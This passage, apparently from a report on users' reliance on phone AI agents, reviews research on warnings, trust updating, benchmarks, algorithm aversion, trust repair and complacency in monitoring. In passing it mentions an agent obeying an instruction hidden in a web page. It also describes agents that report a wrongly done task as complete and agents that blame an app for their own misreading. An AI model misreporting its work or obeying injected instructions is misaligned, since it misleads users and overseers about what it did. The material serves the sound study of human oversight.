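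The timing of the warning made a large difference. In the version where students saw what both buttons paid each time, those warned early chose the risky button in 53% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 80% for those warned late. In another version, where any loss would appear only at the end, much as a silent failure might, the figures were 46% and 71%. Habit explained some of this difference, because students tended to repeat their earlier choices, but Barron and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of the effect came from students giving the early warning more weight.

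The students who were warned late weren't necessarily wrong to keep pressing the risky button. It paid slightly more on average, so it was the better choice for anyone who didn't mind an occasional $15 loss. The experiment shows that a warning has less effect when it comes after good experience, but not how much effect it should have. Barron and colleagues also describe a 1995 case in which the US drug regulator ordered a strong warning on cisapride, a stomach medicine. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among people who had taken it before, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

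By contrast, Harvey, of University College London, reports an experiment in which the amount of experience people had before a warning made no difference, and in which warnings increased risk-taking. *Warning* (Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that warnings can backfire because they draw attention to the behaviour they are meant to prevent, which is usually rewarding and rarely leads to the bad outcome. Its model predicts that a warning will backfire at first if people would hardly have thought of the behaviour otherwise, and that the behaviour will become more common with experience if losses are rare. An experiment on risky clicks supported both predictions.

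The first prediction probably doesn't apply to phone agents, since users don't need a warning to think of not checking. The second does apply, because each unchecked order that arrives correctly saves the user a few seconds, which rewards not checking. A warning that works in the first week may therefore have little effect by the tenth. Makers should still warn users before the first task, because doing so takes almost no effort and the evidence tends to support it, but they shouldn't expect one early warning to keep people checking for months.

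### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

A phone agent does many kinds of task, and users seem to form one overall impression of it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested this with 240 American adults in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Each person did ten rounds of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures, in varying order, with help from what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, people either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

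Participants carried some of their beliefs about the AI into the next task. When two participants' estimates of its accuracy differed by 10 points at the end of one task, they differed by 3 to 4 points at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable with real agents, because a model that misreads menus will probably misread timetables too, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating all of it as a mistake. But 96 good food orders may raise a phone user's confidence in the fifth flight booking more than they should.

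Within each task, people adjusted their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. The researchers worked out how far each person should move by asking beforehand what that person would believe after one right or one wrong answer. For example, someone might put the AI's accuracy at 70% and say that an error would lower this to 63%. When an error came, that person would typically lower their estimate by only three or four points.

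People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Among people who thought it equally accurate, those with more confidence in themselves let it answer less often. Initial estimates of the AI's accuracy depended on personality as well as evidence, and were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

When failures are rare, users' starting beliefs about an agent's failure rate outweigh their experience with it for hundreds of tasks, so the rate is hard to learn through use. Biswas and colleagues found that these starting beliefs come partly from temperament and partly from experience with other tasks. Their participants could learn much more easily than phone users can, because errors were frequent and they saw the right answer after every round.

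People can learn fairly subtle things from immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was right based on how confident it claimed to be, and were told immediately whether their judgment was correct. They became better at correcting for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. When an agent enters the wrong delivery address on a phone, the user may not find out until a parcel fails to arrive three days later.

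Users may also learn less from the pattern of errors than they could. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to how much they used it. Learning which tasks a tool gets wrong would be more useful than learning how many errors it makes, because users would then know where to check.

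### Why a published success rate may not fit one person's phone

If a user's own record with an agent is too short, a longer one might help, such as the results of a benchmark, a standard set of tasks researchers use to compare agents. On *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which simulates real apps, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.27% of tasks. The best model built specifically for operating screens completed 31.42%.

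These benchmark scores are a poor estimate of how often a commercial agent like Gemini makes a costly mistake on everyday errands. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, and newer models should do better than Opus 4.7. Google also limits its agent to chosen apps. Many of the benchmark failures would be visible to a user, who would take over when the agent got stuck.

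Averages also hide large differences between apps. In APPSim-Bench, the leading models completed about 59% to 60% of tasks in Chinese apps but only 39% to 41% in English ones. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gave agents the same kinds of task in competing apps. Average success ranged from 33% to 65% across file managers on one set of tasks, and from about 65% to 81% across text-messaging apps on another. The overall average would badly mislead a user whose favourite app is one of the harder ones.

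Two people using the same app see different screens. One person's messaging app might list three contacts called Anna, and another's none. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) built ten simulated users with different interests and filled ten apps with matching content, such as saved posts, chats and playlists. They gave six openly available models 120 tasks on each user's phone.

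The models completed 47.5% to 53.7% of tasks on average, but only 16.7% to 25.8% of task types for all ten users. Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. Some of that variation would appear even on identical screens, because agents don't always repeat their successes. But the models also did about 12 percentage points worse on the parts of a task that involved user-specific content. A typical error was to open a similarly titled post instead of scrolling on to the right one.

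Wording mattered even more. The models completed 59.3% of tasks when the request named its target exactly and 40.7% when the request only described the target. People who tell an agent to "message Anna Schmidt" may therefore see fewer failures than people who tell it to "message my sister". All six models were small, and the stronger models in commercial agents may handle both problems better. After Park and colleagues trained one model by rewarding it for succeeding on different users' screens, its average success rose from 55.1% to 64.5%, and the share of task types that worked for every user rose from 20.0% to 27.5%.

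Any record, public or personal, also goes out of date, because makers replace the model behind an agent and app developers redesign their screens. Someone who needs 17 months of failure-free runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500 will have used several versions of the agent by then. The early runs tested versions that are no longer in use, and nothing on the phone shows which runs are still relevant to the current one.

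### Measuring more than average success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that average success leaves out most of what people need to know before they rely on an agent. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
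- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm follows when it does.

Whether users can learn from experience depends largely on how consistently an agent fails on the same errands. Two agents might each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of errands, perhaps those that involve choosing a delivery slot, and never on the rest. After one or two failures, its owner can learn to choose delivery slots by hand. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any errand, so its owner can't use one failure to predict which errand will fail next.

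Rabanser and colleagues score an agent on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

One study applied its reliability measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, one for general research tasks and one for customer service, running each task five times. Neither benchmark involves phones. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly overall, and consistency remained low in every model. Many models handled broken tools well but reworded requests poorly. In recent models, stated confidence was closer on average to the actual success rate. Their ability to tell their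 own successes from their failures improved in customer service but not on the research tasks.

That last ability would be especially useful on a phone, because an agent that could identify doubtful bookings could prompt its owner to check only those. But Rabanser and colleagues asked the models for their confidence after the models had finished, whereas a phone agent would have to estimate its confidence before it pressed "Send".

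They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide the worst cases. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average. Severe violations were rare among the newest models. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is also one of the errors a phone user would most want to prevent.

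A correct result can also hide mistakes made along the way. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that phone benchmarks usually check only the final screen or a few milestones, so they can't distinguish a steady run from an erratic one that ended well. For instance, an agent might open the wrong conversation, type half a message there, then go back and finish in the right one. Such a benchmark would count this as a success, but the agent could easily have messaged the wrong person, and the phone's owner would probably want to know.

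Even with better measures, detecting rare failures takes many runs. An agent that fails at random 1 time in 500 would score 0.99 for consistency, and five attempts at a task would usually all succeed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 191 tasks, for a total of 955 basic runs. If a severe failure happens once in 10,000 runs, a test of that size has a 91% chance of containing none. The researchers sensibly recommend repeating tests as agents and their surroundings change, but each round would need to be far larger to catch failures this rare.

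The companies that run these agents can learn much more about rare failures than individual users can. If 100,000 people each gave an agent 20 tasks a week, a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would occur about 200 times a week. One user would need about 1,900 years to give the agent that many tasks. The company would still have to find the silent failures, perhaps from cancelled orders, refunds and complaints, but it could estimate error rates for each app and kind of task, and update them whenever it changed the model.

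## How a failure changes reliance, and for how long

Users react to the individual failures they experience, although a company can count failures across millions of runs. Suppose an agent books an airport car for 6 p.m. instead of 6 a.m., and the user misses a flight. Afterward, the user may trust the agent less. They may also change what they delegate, for instance by booking their own airport cars, or keep delegating everything but check the agent's work more closely. Any of these responses can occur without the others.

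### Trust can fall while behaviour stays the same

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user as saying "I babysit most of [the agent]'s actions" and that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. The user had little trust left and checked nearly everything, but kept delegating.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust doesn't reliably bring a matching change in behaviour. The evidence is thin because only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors and measured what people did next. In that study, trust fell modestly and reliance fell by less. In another, higher risk changed reported trust more than reliance, but the researchers introduced no errors. The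 other four didn't measure behaviour after an error. Still, the conclusion fits Lee and See's account, in which workload and effort, as well as trust, affect reliance.

A conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance describes a similar split between trust and reliance. People rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early in the session than when it came late, but the timing did not significantly affect how closely they followed its advice. Some participants may not have noticed the error.

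Trust can also fall when a machine behaves properly. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen in which 122 people rated a driving system. Their trust fell significantly after a malfunction, and also after the system asked the driver to take over. A phone agent that gets stuck on an unfamiliar screen and asks for help might lose trust in the same way, even though its owner should want it to ask.

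### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that errors change what people delegate. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details.

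Before the forecasts that counted toward their bonus, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Collins reanalysed the data in *An example data analysis*, which gives the exact counts.

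| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Average confidence in the model (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 |

Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Of the people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform across the five studies, 83% saw the model do better. Seeing their own larger errors didn't make people less willing to rely on their own judgement.

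The effect was smaller in a different task, in which 1,036 people online ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts were about half as far off as theirs. According to *Replication report resources*, seeing the model perform still cut the share of people who chose it by about 14 percentage points, and Jung and Seiter found a similar effect when they repeated the study in 2021.

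In the airline task, seeing the model's errors made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. It ranked 6 correctly. After seeing the forecasts, many people had about equal confidence in the model and in themselves, and across the studies most people with equal confidence chose the human over the model.

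A phone user's situation differs in several ways. The admissions model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants repeatedly saw it miss, whereas a phone agent usually gets an order exactly right. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose predictions are nearly perfect. Their participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, while phone users can go back to booking flights themselves and still leave groceries to the agent. The model's advantage was accuracy, but most people can order a sandwich about as accurately as an agent can, so someone who gives up on a phone agent mainly loses time.

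Later studies suggest that the aversion is neither general nor permanent. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, which fits the 65% of the control group who chose the model before seeing it err. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports no systematic preference for human answers when people evaluated answers from both sources.

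In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) gave 87 people a series of forecasting tasks with an algorithmic adviser that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. They found no aversion immediately after the bad advice, and people seemed to give the algorithm more weight over time. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021), people forecast a share price over 40 periods. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) summarizes that study as showing that regular feedback on an algorithm's success rate can gradually reduce people's aversion to it.

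*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found some evidence the other way. People changed their minds in response to an AI's recommendation 10.7% of the time when it had just flatly contradicted something they were sure of, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But many of these contradictions involved people who seldom changed their minds anyway, and the difference was less clear once the analysis accounted for that.

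Reliance can recover through experience only if people keep using the agent. Someone who deletes it after a bad week will never see the hundreds of correct orders that might have changed their mind.

People may be more willing to use an imperfect machine if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to forecast bicycle rentals. Those who could adjust a model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles were more likely to use it than those who couldn't adjust them. Letting users correct a phone agent's plan might also make them more willing to use the agent. But the participants chose whether to use the model after reading its average error and before seeing any of its forecasts, so the study doesn't show that control restores reliance after someone has seen a failure.

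### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

A single failure usually lowers trust more than a single success raises it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose mildly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed, on trials 26 and 40. Yang and colleagues tested 75 people who had to recognize pictures they had seen earlier, with help from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials, and failures changed it more than successes did.

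Reacting more strongly to a failure than to a success isn't necessarily an overreaction, because a failure of a reliable machine carries more information than a success. For the user in the previous section who starts with no firm expectation, a failure after 100 successes should move the estimated failure rate 101 times as far as another success would. In general, the ratio equals the user's expected odds of success. Someone who expects an aid to be right 90% of the time should move their estimate nine times as far after a failure as after a success.

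People's trust ratings seem less lopsided than that. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a benchmark from earlier research in which trust losses are about 1.5 times as large as gains. The comparison is loose, because a trust rating is not an estimate of a failure rate, but it gives little support to the idea that people generally lose too much trust after failures.

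The claim is also little help in predicting where trust ends up. In the simulation, each failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success, but when the robot succeeded 90% of the time, trust losses totaled only 13% of trust gains. Failures were too rare to keep trust down. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but with the same weighting, losses would be an even smaller share of gains for an agent that fails 1 time in 500.

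Real people's trust doesn't always recover as smoothly. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Trust dropped at once, then recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were, so they could evidently see that the model was doing well again and still trust it less. Some participants expressed lasting distrust despite the correct answers that followed.

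The asymmetry can reverse. *Learning to Trust*, the experiment on AI confidence from the previous section, estimated how far each result moved a person's basic trust. Errors moved it more than correct answers did when the AI was overconfident (0.46 against 0.29), but correct answers moved it more when the AI was underconfident (0.51 against 0.14). People seem to learn most from results that contradict the AI's stated confidence. A phone agent that reports every task as complete in the same assured tone probably resembles the overconfident AI whenever it is wrong.

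Trust also depends on an error's consequences. Yang and colleagues found that trust fell further after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong. A passenger who spots the mistaken "6 p.m." before confirming will probably forgive the agent more easily than one who misses the flight. But both have seen the same mistake, so based on the agent's record alone, they should revise their estimates of its error rate equally. The first passenger may therefore learn too little from the near miss.

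### How long a failure keeps people alert

Users who keep delegating after a failure may still check more carefully. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code directly into a file. Participants had to run an automatic check and get a pass before handing in each task.

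In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect but still passed the check. In the remaining two, the check visibly failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions, so participants had no reason to treat a pass as proof that the code was correct.

One silent defect caused code that added up members' charges to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it.

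Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its code. But a targeted check produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in 5 of those the participant failed to see what it meant.

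A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but a single success may have been enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The finding is fragile, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained significant after adjustment for difficulty. But if participants had fixed one more of the 11, the unadjusted difference would no longer have been significant by Fisher's exact test, one of the tests the researchers used (p ≈ 0.14).

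There was also no overall before-and-after effect. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is weak as well, because everyone met the conditions in the same order in both rounds. Half of the "before" cases therefore came in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first. (The counts don't quite agree either: 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, which is 37%.)

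It is uncertain how much of this carries over to phones. A completion notice resembles a passing check, since both suggest success without proving it, but reading code is harder than checking a date or an address. In the study, 57% of silent defects handled by advanced programmers ended up fixed, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Most phone users know where they live and when they want to travel, so they may catch more errors than these programmers did if the screen shows the relevant detail.

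The failure rate was also far higher than a phone agent's. Four of every six tasks began with faulty code, whereas an agent that fails 1 time in 500 would typically complete hundreds of errands between failures. If attention fades after one success, a failure in March won't make a user more careful with a booking in June. However, the programmers lost nothing when the code failed, and someone who has missed a flight may stay careful for longer.

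### Most users relax and a few may give up

Intermittent failures lead users of the same agent to rely on it differently. Most will see no failure in their first hundred tasks, so nothing in their experience prompts them to check its work. A few will lose money or be embarrassed by an early failure, and may abandon an agent that would have served them well for years.

Early failures may be especially damaging. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which people were more likely to lose trust after mistakes early in a session than after later ones, even if the AI performed accurately afterwards. This seems to conflict with the Berlin result, in which an early error left higher ratings than a late one. Perhaps people who saw an early error in Berlin had time to see the AI recover before they rated it, while a phone user may stop using the agent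 before then.

Abandoning an agent after a failure is usually expensive. Suppose an agent saves its owner three minutes on each of 1,000 errands a year, which is worth $900 at $18 an hour. Ten of those errands are flight bookings, and one of them goes wrong and costs $400. Abandoning the agent would lose the owner $900 of saved time a year, while booking only the flights without it would lose $9. Checking each of the ten bookings for ten seconds would cost 50 cents of the owner's time, though a quick check wouldn't catch every error. Abandoning the agent makes sense only if the failure suggests that other errands are at serious risk too, as it might if the agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page.

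Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had at most a $10 bonus at stake, so their results can't show how many people would abandon an agent that lost them a $400 ticket. Some might keep using it but watch it more closely, as the Reddit user did.

Some of the apparently unharmed majority may have been harmed without noticing. Mittal and colleagues presented 73 experienced users of AI agents with possible failures and found that participants rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who merely thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but the difference may also arise because people can report only the failures they notice.

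### Apologies and explanations

An apology can win back some trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot that delivered materials. Average trust was 65.3 at the start, rose to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. After the robot apologized with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On a second task, it recovered only 38%. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the apology from the effect of time.

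Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), earlier robot studies found that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures are repeated, and that breaking a promise reduces trust more than failing after a simpler repair. An agent that fails at random should therefore never tell its owner that a mistake won't happen again. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for the usual repair strategies and cites experiments with repeated failures in which none of these strategies restored trust to its earlier level.

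Researchers disagree about where an agent should put the blame for a failure. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants thought better of AI agents that accepted blame than of those that blamed others. But *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors restored trust best. Calibrated reliance depends on whether the agent's explanation is true. If an agent blames a redesigned app for its own misreading, the user may trust it again but learn the wrong lesson about when to check its work.

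A chatbot may recover best from a mistake by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), self-correction was the only strategy that fixed the error without harming the chatbot's credibility, although some people's trust didn't fully return. Self-correction would be valuable on a phone, where a prompt fix could also save a booking. But the agent must first notice its mistake, and both the agent and the user usually miss silent failures.

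Other accounts of a system's abilities have had less effect. Martell and colleagues gave participants confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback and exercise control. Trust recovered at the same pace in all three groups. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when a label said the algorithms learned over time. Such a label might keep a user from quitting after a harmful failure, but it could also encourage people to check the agent's work less, even if the agent has not improved on the errands they give it.

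Actually improving the agent may not regain users' trust quickly either. Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that better accuracy often fails to restore trust fully, and can help only if users can detect it. If an update cut an agent's failure rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, most users would see no difference for months.

Much of this research measures people's opinions of the machine rather than their later behavior. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), for example, asked 162 people which of three kinds of chatbot apology they preferred. None of these repairs reaches the majority of users, who have not yet noticed a failure. For users who have noticed one, the most useful message would probably name the error and the tasks it could affect, such as "I misread the departure date, so check dates when I book with this airline". This would give the user a reason to change one habit and keep the others.

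### Practice with planted failures

Simulated failures in training could reach both groups, because users would see errors before any real harm occurred. The second half of *Looks Fine to Me* comes close to testing this. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, including any defects they had missed, and then gave them three more tasks.

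| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| made some extra check | 33 of 36 (92%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| made a check relevant to the task | 18 of 36 (50%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |
| recognized the defect | 11 of 36 (31%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |
| fixed the defect | 10 of 36 (28%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |

Participants checked about as often as before, but their checks caught more errors. Phone users need this kind of improvement because checking more often adds time to every errand. In the earlier example of an agent that gets 1 action in 500 wrong, a ten-second check that catches 28% of errors is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $90. If the check catches 51%, that threshold falls to about $49.

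The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because everyone received it and the study can't separate its effect from three tasks' worth of practice. Some participants also became suspicious of the experiment itself, and one said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Although participants became better at finding defects, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so they didn't become better at judging when they had missed one.

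A phone maker could try something similar with practice orders that involve no real money. A new user might review five carts and itineraries, one with a wrong date and another with last month's address, and then see which errors they had missed. The session could show an overconfident user how easily a wrong order looks right, and let someone recovering from a bad failure practise the check that would have caught it. It should also include plenty of correct orders and state how rare real errors are. Otherwise, people might think the agent fails two times in five and start checking every order, however minor.

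It is doubtful that the benefit would last. The second round came directly after the feedback, and the study didn't retest participants weeks later. If attention fades as quickly as the 1-in-11 result suggests, a single session during setup would achieve little, and makers would have to repeat the practice periodically. Knowledge of where to look might last longer than alertness, though, since a user who has learned that the checkout page hides the delivery address can still use that fact months later.

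## How closely users watch an agent at work

A user who knows the checkout page hides the delivery address still has to look at the address while the agent enters it. In Gemini, the user has to open the live view of the hidden display and be ready to stop the task. Plant operators and pilots similarly monitor machines that nearly always work.

### Why people miss rare failures

Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on a person to notice when the automation goes wrong. But even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and people don't closely watch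 an alarm that has worked well for a long time.

Gemini's confirmation requests are an alarm of this kind, and the user is the backup when one fails to appear.

Bainbridge also observed that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A phone user who opens the live view halfway through a booking hasn't had that preparation. They may see car prices without knowing which airport the agent picked two screens earlier.

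Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect of constant automation reliability in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In the main experiment, 24 people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They had to notice and handle any faults the system missed. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

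When people had other work to do, those with the steady automation caught about a third of its failures, while those with the changeable automation caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, 16 people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures efficiently with either kind.

A background phone agent is hard to monitor because its reliability has no pattern that the user can see and because it is meant to free the user to do something else. Most errands take only a minute or two, so nobody has to watch it for half an hour. The boredom that Bainbridge described therefore matters less than distraction from whatever else the user is doing.

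The simulated automation also failed every few minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman tested a failure rate closer to a phone agent's in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had several tasks rather than one, or if it came late in the session rather than early.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking straight at the screen. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned that the answer was nearly always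 "no" and gave up searching sooner.

Some of those misses may have been slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had apparently pressed "no" out of habit and realised their mistake a moment later. A phone agent that waited ten seconds before sending a message could give its owner the same chance to correct a slip, but this would help only if the owner had looked at the message.

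These percentages don't apply directly to phones, because most people would recognise a wrong date for their own holiday, while the gauge readings and hidden tools in the experiments had no personal meaning to participants. The effect of rarity should carry over better, since an agent that fails 1 time in 500 fails less often than targets appeared in any of these experiments.

### When not looking is reasonable

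Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system less after it has worked well for a while. The term implies fault, and Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure isn't enough to prove it. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal observer will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that the person checked the system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warranted.

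The earlier rule for checking, p × d × L > c, can also show roughly when it is worth watching a phone agent work. Watching a 90-second task from start to finish costs $0.45 at $18 an hour, nine times as much as a ten-second check. If 1 task in 500 goes wrong and a watcher would catch 60% of the errors, watching is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $375. Watching a $5 food order saves about half a cent on average, so it is sensible never to watch one.

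Watching 1,000 tasks of 90 seconds each over a year would take 25 hours. If the agent saves three minutes per task, or 50 hours in all, its owner would spend half of the saved time watching the live view.

A user who watches the earlier screens may catch a wrong delivery address that a final check would miss because the checkout page doesn't show it. For an expensive parcel, that could justify 90 seconds of watching, although a checkout page that showed the address would let the user catch the error in two seconds.

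People can be complacent even when the stakes are high, as a fatal Tesla crash shows. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 695 publicly reported incidents in which people were harmed in dealings with AI systems. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On the final trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Hands on the wheel are only a rough measure of attention, but with a life at stake, no plausible failure rate could have justified so little supervision.

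Most phone errands are much closer to the food order than to the crash. The exceptions are errands like the coffee order that also changes the default address. Users have no reason to watch these errands.

### What people say they would watch

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, researchers from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University (Cheng, Liang et al., 2026) asked 20 employees of a large technology company to give tasks to what seemed to be a web agent. A researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Each participant worked through six tasks on a shopping site or a holiday rental site. In one task, the simulated agent got stuck in a loop, and in another it chose the wrong option and reported the task as complete. Other tasks involved making a purchase or contacting a person.

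Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible at all times. They said this made them more confident and helped them feel in control. But they generally agreed that they wouldn't follow the actions in full detail in real life, since that would not be "saving a whole lot of time or energy", as one put it. Some would rather do their own work while the agent ran, particularly if the task was low-risk, they knew exactly what they wanted, or they were confident in the agent.

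Low risk is a good reason not to watch an agent, but confidence based on only a few error-free runs is a weaker one. One participant expected people to let an agent pay for pizzas without hesitation once it had worked correctly "the first few times".

Familiarity with the app mattered too. A participant who had never registered a bus card wanted the agent to go through it step by step, although little was at stake. This makes some sense, because people who don't know what the right screens look like can't tell from the result alone whether the agent filled them in correctly. It also means they will watch most closely when they are least able to recognise an error.

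Many participants used the interrupt button, typically when the agent made a mistake or kept repeating the same steps. But they were sitting in front of the screen and thinking aloud for a researcher, so the study doesn't show how often they would interrupt an agent at home. One participant pointed out that the button doesn't help someone who isn't watching. Others wanted the agent to notify them of problems. It can do this for a visible failure, such as a missing product, but not for an error it has overlooked.

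Professionals who work with agents every day also limit how much they watch them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and concluded that they aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Besides monitoring the agent live, the developers set limits in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same shortcut that let many silent defects through in *Looks Fine to Me*.

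Phone users have a version of each method: they can restrict the agent's permissions, correct its plan, open the live view, and check the order afterwards. These methods help developers more, because developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a phone user may be unable to take back a message.

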